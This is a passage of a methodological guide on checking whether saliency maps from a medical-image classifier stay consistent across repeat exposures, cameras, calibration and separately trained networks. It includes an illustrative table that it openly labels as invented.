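4. **Change the device.** Photograph the same lesions with the other cameras, align the pictures and compare averages of 16 exposures. Repeat the comparison after calibrating each camera.
5. **Check the prediction.** Record the label and the score for every image, and report pairs with different labels separately.
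6. **Compare different lesions.** The similarity between their maps shows how much agreement to expect from the network's general habits alone.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) left out repeat testing because a fixed method applied to a fixed network gives the same result every time. This is true for a stored file, but a camera produces a new file with each exposure, so the protocol needs both the second and third steps. The comparison of different lesions follows Bhat and colleagues, who also averaged each person's results first so that people with many scans did not count for more. The clinic should likewise average the results for each lesion first.

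The following figures are invented to show how to interpret the results.

| Comparison | Top-1,000 overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same file, map computed twice | 90% | 0.95 |
| Two single exposures, same camera | 65% | 0.80 |
| Two averages of 16, same camera | 85% | 0.92 |
| Two averages of 16, different cameras | 50% | 0.70 |
| The same after calibration | 80% | 0.90 |
| Different lesions | 15% | 0.45 |

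In this example, random error lowers the overlap from 90% to 65%, and averaging recovers most of the loss. A clinic that stopped there would conclude that its maps were reliable and miss the effect of the second camera, which lowers the overlap to 50%. Calibration brings it back to 80%, so most of the difference between the cameras comes from errors that dark frames and flat fields can correct. The rank correlation of 0.70 between cameras is less impressive than it appears, because the correlation for different lesions is already 0.45.

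If doctors want to use the maps to learn which tissue indicates disease, the clinic should also compare maps from separately trained networks. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared two networks of the same design on medical images. The average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.18 and 0.27 for SmoothGrad in the paper's two sets of results, the lowest of the methods tested. It was 0.64 and 0.84 for XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Repetto and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks when the image changed, so a method can do well in one of these tests and badly in the other.

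Cameras of the same model may share an error, such as a wrong black level in their software, and the maps would then agree even if they were all wrong. At least one camera in the fourth step should therefore be a different model, and the clinic should check one of the cameras against a target of known brightness and colour.
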